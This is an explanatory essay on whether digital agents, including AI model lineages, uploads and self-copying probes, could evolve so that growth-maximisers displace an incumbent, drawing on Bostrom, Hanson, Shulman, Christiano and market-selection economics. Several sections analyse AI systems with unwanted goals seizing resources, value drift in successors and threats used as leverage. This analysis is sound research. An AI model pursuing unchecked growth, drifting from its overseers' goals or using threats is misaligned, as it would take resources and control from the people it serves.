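# Evolutionary Competition Among Digital Agents and Whether a Stable System Can Survive It

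## What it takes for digital agents to evolve

A digital agent is a goal-directed system that exists as software, so people or the agent itself can copy it, alter it and run it again. The term covers today's AI systems as well as things nobody has built yet, such as uploaded minds (human minds reproduced in software) and spacecraft that build more spacecraft. If some kinds of agent multiply faster than others, a population of digital agents could change much as populations of living things do, with the faster-spreading kinds crowding out the rest. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked how this would affect, in the long run, the things that people or AI systems want to preserve.

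Suppose one established system, the incumbent, holds 99.9% of all computing power, energy and raw materials. Each generation, it invests 99% of its income in growth and spends the other 1% on something it values for its own sake, such as looking after people or preserving forests. The remaining 0.1% of resources belongs to a growth-maximiser, an agent that wants only to expand and spends all its income on doing so. It might be an outside rival, a faulty copy of the incumbent or a successor that the incumbent designed. If growth is proportional to investment, the growth-maximiser gains about 1% on the incumbent every generation. The question is whether the incumbent's share of resources will fall towards zero, an outcome this report calls displacement.

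*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally models nearly the same contrast, between a type of AI that gives up some resources to provide a service to humans and a type that uses all of its resources to replicate itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures of this kind in 2004, though the basic idea is much older.

### From Butler to artificial life

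In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, recounts that Butler noticed machinery was developing far faster than animals or plants and concluded that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed, repair and build them. He then imagined machines with their own reproductive organs, and recommended destroying every machine while there was still time.

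It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the argument. He expanded it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he said the chapter containing it only showed how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. Even so, his point about reproduction has held up well. Butler argued that a machine need not copy itself by itself to count as reproducing, since other machines already made most machines, and commerce gave people every reason to make them "breed better and better". Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall had imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and natural selection would follow.

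More than a century later, Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that human-designed organisms would appear within fifty to a hundred years, reproduce, and evolve. They thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. They also expected the evolution to be very fast because it would be partly "Lamarckian". Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring, but a machine that learns something useful can write it directly into the design of the next machine. Farmer and Belin feared self-reproducing weapons that nobody could dismantle. They also hoped for successors wiser than humans, and thought it shallow to reject artificial life merely because it might replace its makers.

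### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

Biologists usually reduce natural selection to a short list of conditions. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) examines several versions of this list. In the best known, Richard Lewontin's, members of a population must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The list does not include genes, bodies or any wish to reproduce.

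The requirements for evolution are also looser than they first appear. Godfrey-Smith points out that parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Variation can be directed, even aimed at improvement, and selection can come from a breeder as well as from the natural environment. So evolutionary theory can still apply to AI systems when human engineers are involved.

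Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet the fast type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the slow type by about 1.41. Fitness therefore has to be the rate at which an agent of a given type leaves copies or successors in a given environment. A lineage is an agent together with all the copies and successors that descend from it.

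Ordinary software partly meets the conditions. A computer virus carries a description of itself and copies it from machine to machine. In 1988 one spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at many universities and national laboratories. But Farmer and Belin observed that random changes to a virus's code almost always broke it, so the viruses of that time evolved mainly through programmers rewriting them.

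AI models come closer. In Lo and Zhao's account, a model lineage replicates through deployment and distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), varies through training, and competes with other lineages for computing power, capital and attention. None of this requires intent. Companies run more copies of the models that serve them well, so those models reproduce more. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines a program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants.

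Uploaded minds are still hypothetical, but they would be able to evolve. An upload would be a file, so a copy would start with the same memories and character as the original. Copies would then diverge through experience or editing. An upload that was happy to run as ten thousand copies, each working for little more than the cost of its electricity, would leave more copies than one that wanted leisure or disliked having duplicates.

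The principle behind self-copying machines dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann sketched a device that carries its own description and assembles copies of itself from spare parts. Farmer and Belin report that a NASA study group later considered self-copying machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, and concluded that 100 metric tons of material would be enough to start. Probes that copied themselves as they spread between stars could vary through copying errors or redesign, and those that set off again soonest would reach the most new sites.

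### How digital reproduction differs from biological

A computer can copy a file bit for bit and then check the result, which no animal can do with its genome. Perfect copying produces no variety, so new variants come mostly from deliberate redesign, which can be drastic. Harris contrasts DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with an AI system that designs a descendant so different that the two have little in common after a single generation. Digital heredity can thus be nearly perfect when an agent copies itself and quite weak when it builds a successor.

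Generations can also be short. A human generation takes about 25 years, while a copied program can start work as soon as the copying ends. Training a large new model takes weeks or months, but agents can be changed faster in other ways. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much faster a population adapts when acquired traits can be inherited. In their model, the environment changes so that most of the population behaves in an outdated way, while a small minority already has the best behaviour. Under Darwinian evolution, the majority never changes, so the population adapts only as the minority outgrows it, which takes longer the rarer the minority is at the start. Under Lamarckian evolution, the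 majority learns, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best each generation and passing on the gain. If that fraction is a tenth, the majority closes 99% of the gap in 44 generations, however rare the minority was. Adaptation is faster still under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, in which the learners also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

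This helps an incumbent up to a point, because it could adopt a rival's better engineering long before the rival outgrew it. But if the rival's whole advantage comes from spending nothing on people or forests, adopting it means giving up what the incumbent set out to protect. The model also depends on a reliable outside judge to pick the best variant. When Lo and Zhao replace that judge with one that has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

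### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, found a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's reproductive output divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted toward parents with more offspring.

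The two terms can cancel. Godfrey-Smith gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth, the rich have more children, and wealth runs in families. Selection alone would raise average wealth from 1.67 to 1.78 units, but some children end up poorer than their parents, which brings the average back to exactly 1.67. The population therefore meets all of Lewontin's conditions without changing.

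We can apply the equation to the incumbent by setting z to 1 for agents that hold its goals and 0 for the rest. Suppose 99.9% of agents hold them at the start. If those goals reduce fitness by 1%, the selection term lowers the share by about 0.00001 in the first generation. If one copy in a thousand also loses the goals through a fault, which is a form of value drift, the transmission term lowers the share by about 0.001, a hundred times as much. While rivals are rare, copying errors threaten the incumbent's goals far more than competition does.

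Poor transmission can hurt the growth-maximisers too. If z is fitness, the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which is never negative. Harris shows that mean fitness therefore cannot fall when offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, a result that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. With imperfect inheritance, it can fall. In a population split evenly between two types, one of them 1% fitter, selection raises mean fitness by only about 0.0025% per generation. If copying faults reduce offspring's fitness by more than that on average, mean fitness will fall even though selection favours the fitter type throughout.

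Some theorists regard the Price equation as empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that, as far as he knows, he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, and that he meant no insult, because much of mathematics consists of rewriting one thing in a more revealing form. Gardner defends the equation as a definition of selection, not a forecast. The critics are right that it cannot, on its own, track a population over many generations, so it cannot predict whether an incumbent will fall. But it applies to anything with ancestors and descendants, including software, and it separates the question of whether the incumbent's goals reduce fitness from the question of whether its copies keep those goals.

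### What a 1% advantage does

Following a population over time requires an extra assumption, and the simplest is that the advantage stays constant. If a rival type leaves 1% more copies per generation than the incumbent type, the ratio of rivals to incumbents grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For rivals to go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9%, that ratio has to rise from 1/999 to 999, a factor of 998,001. That takes ln(998,001) / ln(1.01) generations, or about 1,390.

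| Rival's share | Generations | Time at one generation a day | Time at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 0.6 years | 5,800 years |
| 10% | 470 | 1.3 years | 11,800 years |
| 50% | 690 | 1.9 years | 17,400 years |
| 90% | 910 | 2.5 years | 22,900 years |
| 99.9% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 34,700 years |

A change that would take humans longer than recorded history takes fast-copying software less than four years. A rival's initial rarity gives little protection against it. In Lo and Zhao's Darwinian model, the time needed grows with the logarithm of that rarity, divided by the rival's growth advantage. With a 1% advantage, a rival ten times rarer at the start needs only about 230 more generations. Doubling the advantage to 2% halves the time.

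These figures assume that the incumbent does nothing for 1,390 generations and that the rival is numerous enough not to die out by chance early on. The first assumption is strong, because even at a generation a day, the rival needs nearly eight months to reach 1% of the population, and an incumbent that monitored the population would have that long to respond.

### Conquest, outgrowth and change from within

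Rivals can displace an incumbent by conquest, taking its resources through force, theft or sabotage. They do not need to grow faster than the incumbent, or even reproduce. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which nothing reproduces and one type dies off faster than another. He calls this culling, and largely accepts that it is not natural selection by itself. The self-reproducing weapons that worried Farmer and Belin would combine conquest with reproduction. Whether conquest succeeds depends above all on how hard it is to seize resources compared with holding them.

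A rival can also outgrow an incumbent without attacking it. If the incumbent grows 5% a generation and the rival grows 6%, the incumbent gets richer every generation but eventually holds a negligible share of the total. This can continue only while there are unclaimed resources. Once everything has an owner, the rival can expand only by buying from the incumbent or taking from it.

An incumbent system can change from within, even without a rival. Its copies, its successors or its later self can come to hold different goals through a copying fault, a badly judged redesign, or a deliberate decision to drop a commitment that takes many resources to keep. Strong defences against outsiders do not prevent this, so a system that had defeated every competitor would still be exposed to it.

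## The view that open competition eliminates what agents value

The most pessimistic view is that, under open competition, an agent that spends resources on anything besides growth will eventually lose them or hold only a negligible share. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how this could happen to minds like ours. Six years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the same pressure mathematically in space colonisation.

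### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Its supporters see a long trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness, and expect it to continue. Bostrom's first objection is that the trend may owe much to luck. Even if life on 99.9% of inhabited planets died out before observers evolved, all observers would find themselves on the lucky planets, looking back on an unbroken run of success. That run is poor evidence that success was likely. His second objection, which takes up most of the paper, is that even an inevitable trend can end. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and asks whether evolution could continue to produce more complex and capable systems while eliminating everything people care about.

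One of Bostrom's two scenarios begins with uploads that hire out parts of their own thinking. An upload rents a better arithmetic module instead of doing its own arithmetic, then does the same with language, and finally pays an "executive" module to read its goals and run its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so minds break up into interchangeable modules. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich, technologically brilliant economy in which nothing is conscious, neither the modules nor the vast structures built from them. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their lives go well, but he worries about an economy that has nobody in it to benefit.

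The argument is weakest where it infers that efficient agents would be unconscious. Bostrom accepts that modules might have to fit together so closely that something like a whole human mind remains the best unit, and says only that we have no good reason to be confident of this. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that any intelligent agent that can model itself and reflect on its own states may be conscious. If so, even brutal competition would leave plenty of consciousness, because serious competitors would need to be intelligent. Carlsmith regards this as an open question, and no theory of consciousness is yet good enough to settle it.

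Bostrom's other scenario avoids the problem because everyone in it stays conscious. They lose everything they enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and friendship. A taste for these things helped our ancestors reproduce, but it might not help an upload. The fittest worker could be one that never stops doing dull, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

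People have been able to afford more of these pleasures over the past two hundred years, which seems to count against this view. Bostrom answers that human wants are out of step with present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Given enough time, selection would probably produce people who wanted children more or disliked contraception. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, already average about nine children per woman. Such changes take generations among biological humans, and in the meantime the economy can grow faster than the population, which is why average incomes have risen. A population of uploads, however, could double in days. Unless something limited copying, incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay their running costs, leaving nothing for art.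 Settling space would not prevent this, because even colonists moving at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to a power of the elapsed time, while the population grew exponentially.

Bostrom notes that people's Pleistocene ancestors already did many "useless" things like dancing and telling jokes, so this mismatch does not explain why such habits exist. He explains them as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and poetry or generous parties may show something similar about people. Play and art might survive among uploads for the same reason, but Bostrom doubts that we can count on it. Software does not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect an upload directly, which would take fewer resources than judging it by its displays. Many displays of this kind also have no value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies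 of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

### Ten per cent growth against nine

Bostrom calls agents that remain conscious and keep such interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing. He counts them as beaten if they lose their resources and die out, or if competitors merely outgrow them.

To see how far outgrowth can go, suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows 10% a year. The other spends some of its income on art and grows 9% a year. After t years, the artists' share of all wealth is

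share = 1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^t)

This gives 29% after 100 years, 14% after 200, 6% after 300 and about 1% after 500. Over those 500 years, the artists' wealth also grows by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the faster group has taken space, sunlight and matter that the artists would have put to better use. Whether he is right depends on what one values. There are 98% fewer flourishing lives than an equal split would have provided, but that matters little to someone who only wants a flourishing civilisation to exist somewhere.

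The calculation assumes steady growth for five centuries, which is physically doubtful. If energy use rose in step with wealth, a group that began with the whole world's present consumption and grew 10% a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 320 years. The artists would still have about 5% then. Once growth stops, a group gains nothing more by reinvesting, and the artists could keep their 5% for as long as they could defend it.

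This outcome also depends on there being no property rights in unclaimed resources, so that whoever arrives first can keep them. If the two groups had agreed in advance to divide those resources equally and enforced the division, each would end up with half, however slowly the artists developed theirs. If nobody enforces property rights in existing holdings either, a group with 99% of all wealth could probably take the last 1% by force, leaving the artists worse off than the figures show.

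Finally, the argument assumes that the artists spend on art as they go. If they reinvested everything for 500 years before turning to art, they would have half of all wealth when they began making it. That possibility is the basis of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that an agent with any goals can copy whatever strategy a rival uses to gain power.

### Control over what counts as fit

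If flourishing reduces fitness, Bostrom sees only two remedies. One is to prevent fitness-maximising agents from arising. He thinks this would fail because error-checking can stop random copying faults but cannot rule out surprises from learning and self-improvement. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if they could.

The other remedy is to change the conditions that determine which agents are fit. Laws and customs are part of an agent's environment, just as climate is. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds until eudaemonic agents were again among those leaving the most copies. It would not have to eliminate all other agents. Unconscious robots that enlarged the economy could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources, even if their share of it shrank.

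Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets on their own will preserve what agents value, even though people who value art can pay for it. First, efficient agents may rob the others, or lobby for laws that amount to robbery. Second, value drift may reduce the number of eudaemonic agents, unless as many others become eudaemonic. Third, even if a million people all want flourishing minds to exist in the distant future, each may spend their money on something else, because they know that one contribution will make no noticeable difference.

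Local action would not be enough either. A country that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind countries that did not, and might abandon the tax early because it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution.

Much of this argument is conditional. Bostrom asserts that past progress does not guarantee future progress, that some agents will be willing to give up everything for fitness, and that these agents will prevail if flourishing reduces fitness and nobody changes the conditions. He writes that we have no strong reason to believe either that flourishing reduces fitness or that it does not. He also leaves open what would happen in a war between these agents and eudaemonic ones. Unlike plants competing for light, intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced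 ones might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side early and stay safe. He also does not claim that people should start building a singleton, which might become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom makes a good case against complacency, but how likely his scenarios are depends mostly on the premise that flourishing reduces fitness, which he does not defend.

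### Hanson's race between the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, derives that loss from a model of space colonization. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, in "seeds", small craft that carry everything needed to start a colony. After a seed lands, its colony grows and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the oasis. All colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving. They differ in what they want, and their descendants resemble them enough for selection to act on those differences.

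Each colony decides how long to grow before launching, and how fast, how far and how well protected its seeds should be. A colony that waits longer can afford more seeds but loses time. Seeds that fly faster or farther are more likely to hit something on the way, and shielding them uses resources that could have gone into more seeds. In simplified form, the number of seeds that survive per colony is

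G = R(s) / (C × A)

where R(s) is the amount a colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number that must leave for one to arrive. If each hop covers a distance x and takes T years from one landing to the next, the lineage advances at speed x/T. Hanson finds the speed of the frontier by making x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more, so that colonists at least replace themselves.

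Selection pushes the frontier to that limit. Suppose colonies at the leading edge each produce two surviving seeds. A lineage that launched a little earlier might produce only 1.5, but it would still multiply while pulling ahead, and would soon be the leading edge. This can repeat until G falls to 1 and there is no surplus left to trade for speed. On average, only one seed from each oasis then founds a new colony, even if the oasis launches a million. With a million seeds, shielding that halved the risk per light-year would raise a seed's chance of survival from one in a million to one in a thousand, so colonists would spend up to a thousand times as many resources per seed to get it.

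A lineage can lose out by being only slightly slower than its rivals. Two lineages might both hop 10 light-years at a time, one taking 119 years per hop and the other 120 because it spends a year on art. After 1,000 hops, the faster lineage is 10,000 light-years from home. The slower one is 83 light-years behind, more than eight hops, and others take the best oases before it arrives.

Most colonists eventually fall behind the leading edge, and Hanson assumes that they keep the preferences that selection favoured there. They try to catch up, accepting worse oases and staying longer at each as the good ones fill, but they refuse to wait for resources that grow too slowly. The 1998 model therefore leaves few colonists, much debris and plenty of unused material far behind the frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing. He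 suggested that such a wave might have passed our solar system without touching it, which would help explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that settled regions can recover if colonists leave even a little capital behind at a few oases. The people who stay can rebuild and resettle their surroundings, turning the region "from dead and empty to lively and full". Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavors leaving this capital behind, because doing so diverts so few resources. Hanson also assumes that seizing a developed oasis takes far more resources than holding one. The first colonists to stay can then keep their oasis indefinitely, and their habits, which may be arbitrary, shape the region for a long time.

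The model is weaker as an argument for displacement because most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, and harsh selection at the edge need not determine what happens there. The original incumbent's values may still be lost, however, because the people who stay behind descend from frontier colonists, and nothing in the model makes them care about what the founders cared about.

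Hanson neither praises nor condemns any of this. He thinks frontier colonists could find value and happiness in hard lives, as people living near subsistence have done for most of history. He sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He also accepts that a strong central government could prevent the race by making sure, before colonists dispersed, that they all had similar aims. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, he explained that acting later would be very hard because colonists at the frontier already travel at the fastest sustainable speed. The resources needed to catch a group that has slipped ahead therefore rise roughly exponentially with its lead.

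The race also depends on colonists making many short hops. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers probes that fly directly from one galaxy to another. Colonisation then takes few generations, so selection has little time to work. High speed also takes few resources compared with what colonists could reach. On Sandberg's figures, a civilisation able to convert matter perfectly into energy could use the mass of one solar system to send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of 10¹⁵ stars, at 96% of the speed of light. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely go, so using more resources eventually brings no further gain.

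In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups with the same technology leave the same place at the same time, and the richer group reaches every target first. An incumbent with 99.9% of all resources would therefore win such a race if it chose to compete. Sandberg still expects serious waste if colonists leave without agreed rules. Rivals that had all reached the speed limit might launch huge numbers of extra probes to improve their chances of winning, or fight over what they found.

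### Races nobody wants and contests one side wants

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extended the worry from uploads and starships to ordinary life. The title comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem about Moloch, the god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children. In one of Alexander's examples, rats live comfortably on an island and make art until their population reaches the limit of the food supply. One sect then gives up art to forage more and leaves more offspring, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and cancer. One competitor sacrifices something valuable for an advantage, the others must follow or disappear, and in the end nobody is ahead and the valuable thing is gone. He lists spare resources, physical limits, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters,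 and coordination as restraints on the process, and expects technology to weaken the first three. In his reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that real competition has so far been much less destructive. Governments hand out fairly little corporate welfare, for example, and scientists have cooperated to improve poor statistical methods.

Carlsmith objects that Alexander's essay does not properly separate mutually harmful races, in which every party would prefer that everyone slow down, from one-sided contests, in which at least one party wants what is happening.

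Suppose two civilisations both want to fill galaxies with art and are racing for 100 of them. If each gets half and burns 30% of its galaxies to travel faster, each has 35 left for art. If they agree to take 50 each and travel slowly, each keeps all 50. Both gain from the agreement, so the hard part is trusting and enforcing it, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology for making binding commitments will help. But if one of the two is a growth-maximiser, it gains nothing from agreeing to slow down. The civilisation that wants art then has to match its speed, accept a smaller share, or prevent it from becoming powerful.

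Carlsmith puts Hanson's colonisation race in the first category, which fits how such a race might begin. But selection in Hanson's model acts on what colonists want as well as on what they do. After enough hops, the colonists at the frontier descend from those who cared most about staying in front. Alexander's rats could change in the same way. The first to abandon art may miss it, but their distant descendants may never have wanted it. A mutually harmful race that lasts long enough can therefore become a one-sided contest, because the descendants at the frontier would refuse an agreement to go slowly that the founders might all have signed.

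## The view that patient agents can keep their values and still compete

Selection acts only on what agents do. An agent that values art but puts off pursuing it until the contest is over can grow as fast as a growth-maximiser, so neither displaces the other. On this view, competition eliminates values only when agents act on them too early.

### Settling first and spending later

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, applied this argument to space colonisation in 2012, as Tomasik (2013) notes in *The Future of Darwinism*. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Both would need self-copying probes carrying an AI system, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many billions of gigabytes of data. An instruction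 to create happy lives at the end, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to that data. Since data storage would be only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is less than four days at the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would affect their progress far more.

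In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. Suppose the slower civilisation starts d light-years from its rival and is slower by a fraction ε. On the side facing away from the rival, it reaches empty stars first out to a distance of about

d / ε

because the rival has d extra light-years to cover and makes up ε light-years for each one travelled. Beyond that distance, the rival has gone round it and taken everything. If the two start 10 light-years apart and ε is one trillionth, the distance is 10 trillion light-years. But the universe is expanding, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, and Shulman put the reachable ones within a few billion light-years. The Locusts would run out of galaxies long before they got round, and the two civilisations would split the universe almost equally.

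The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed whenever this gained them more than it used up, but they would stop sooner than the Locusts. As empty territory ran out, extra speed would win fewer and fewer new systems, and the Eudaimonians would not burn the last systems because they wanted happy lives. Hanson, commenting on Shulman's post, agreed that patient colonists who held much of the early frontier could end up with much of whatever survived the race, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

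Shulman's figure of one trillionth is a guess about machines that nobody has designed, but the argument would still hold if the number were larger. Storing a goal takes little space, so a patient goal could seriously handicap a probe only by changing what it does on the way, and a patient probe does the same things as one that maximises growth.

### Selection for patience

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, extended the argument to finance, politics and families. He argues that someone who wants a universe full of happy people and a rival who wants one full of his own copies will both start by gathering resources and defending themselves, since otherwise the other would take over the territory. He concludes that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors earn more over time, people who care about the future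 may have more children as a way to influence it, and political groups that care about the next century will give up victories today to shape it. He calls this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

History does not look much like this, and *Why might the future be good?* offers two explanations. The first is that animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives for food, sex and safety, so the animals that spread are the ones whose drives happen to make them spread. Organisations have a milder form of the same problem, because one that values growth for its own sake expands more easily than one that values growth as a means to something else. The second explanation is that reproduction copies values badly. Children do not simply inherit their parents' ideals, and a foundation can expand only by hiring people, who pull it towards the values of the general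 population. Machines that planned far ahead and passed on their goals exactly would have neither problem.

Christiano also expected patience to make the future good, because the preferences people express about the distant future are mostly altruistic. He guessed that a world shaped by those preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. But religious fanatics, extreme nationalists and egoists can also plan for the next thousand years. Tomasik points out that a selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care what happens a million years from now.

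Tomasik also doubts that a very long horizon gives much advantage over rivals who look less far ahead but plan just as well. Corporations and rich people already have great influence over governments, and he does not see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. If AI turned out to be the decisive opportunity, rich egoists would invest in AI companies too. He accepts that altruism may not disappear, since far-sighted altruists can fight for power as hard as anyone, but he expects it to remain a minority value. By default, he guesses that the future mix of selfish and altruistic forces will resemble the mix among powerful people today, partly because people can easily build convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions.

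A company with a twenty-year plan and one with a million-year plan may do the same things for a decade, but over many centuries a slightly higher rate of saving compounds. Economists have worked out when this is enough to decide who survives.

### Which investors survive

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets select firms much as nature selects organisms. In his view, a firm that makes a profit survives, whatever reasoning or motive produced the profit. *Market Competition and Selection*, by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2007), quotes his statement that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success".

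In *Evolution and market behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) asked which investors would end up with the wealth in such a process. When everyone saves the same fraction, it goes to the investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth using correct probabilities. Suppose each year is wet with probability 60% and dry otherwise, and a dollar bet on the correct outcome returns two dollars while a dollar bet on the wrong one returns nothing. An investor who puts 60% of their money on wet and 40% on dry will grow it by about 2% a year in the long run. An investor who knows the same odds but dislikes risk, and so splits the money equally, will have no growth and will eventually hold a negligible share of the wealth.

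The result changes when investors can also choose how much to save. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in complete markets, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine which consumers survive. A market is complete if, for every possible event, people can buy or sell a claim that pays out only if that event happens. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year compared with this year, so more patient people have higher discount factors. Attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives, because differences in saving offset differences in how people invest.

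In the simplest case, in which everyone's utility is the logarithm of consumption, the ratio between two people's consumption after t years is

c_A / c_B = k × (β_A / β_B)^t × (p_A / p_B)

Here k is the ratio at the start, β is each person's discount factor, and p is the probability that each person assigned in advance to the events that occurred. If two people have the same beliefs and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the more patient one can start with 0.1% of all consumption and reach half of it in about 660 years. But if a fair coin decides each year's events, someone who believes it lands heads 60% of the time loses about 2% a year relative to someone who knows it is fair, which is more than enough to cancel this advantage in patience.

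The formula doesn't include what people buy. Someone who spends on forests survives as well as someone who spends on yachts, if the two are equally patient and well informed. This supports Shulman and Christiano's view. But an incumbent that spends 1% of its income on people and forests every generation is less patient, in the formula's terms, than a growth-maximiser that spends nothing. The incumbent will lose unless it postpones that spending.

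Norman, an economist at Oxford, connects this result to biology. With logarithmic utility and a further technical condition, shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for competing types in a population. In that equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average. In these markets, fitness consists of patience and accuracy.

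The theorem depends on demanding conditions. People must honour contracts for as long as the contest lasts, and nobody can steal. Blume and Easley found that tastes can affect survival again if people cannot trade claims on some risks. The theorem also assumes that total consumption stays within fixed limits. In an economy that keeps growing, people who get little satisfaction from extra wealth will spend earlier and lose ground to equally patient people who always want more. Colonists scattered across many star systems, with no common court and a growing supply of territory, would meet few of these conditions.

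### One per cent against ninety-nine

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed that AI systems with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. Following an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, he divided the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group can do whatever the AI systems do, then by symmetry each can expect the same share of the future, and people as a whole can expect 99%. The name comes from a game theory proof that in some games, such as Hex, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

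The influence people gain this way has to be flexible, since they do not yet know how they will want to use it. The argument also favours the larger side. A group with 99% of resources can copy a plan that relies on working with people who share its goals, but a group with 1% has too few such people to do the same. An incumbent with 99.9% is therefore in an excellent position, but the 99.9% it can expect to keep is an average. A winner-take-all war that the incumbent has a 99.9% chance of winning gives the same average as a peaceful division.

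Christiano calls the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways in which it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to choose its goals. If every such system wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. The assumption could also fail because of threats. A group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, and the holders of the other 99% would gain nothing by making the same threat.

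A surprise attack is also hard to copy. One reader of Christiano's post described a gunfighter who plans to imitate his equally quick opponent, and finds out too late that the opponent's strategy was to shoot first. Another reader answered that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy existed, and both men could have shot first. An incumbent could likewise suppress a rival before it attacks, but only if the incumbent knows the rival is there.

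### Growth-maximisers and the limits of bargaining

Unlike a paperclip-maker, a growth-maximiser does not want to do anything with its resources in the end. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like" and regards them as the most worrying exception to the assumption. A growth-maximiser that reached a new galaxy might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy could do the same, but it would have little left to use.

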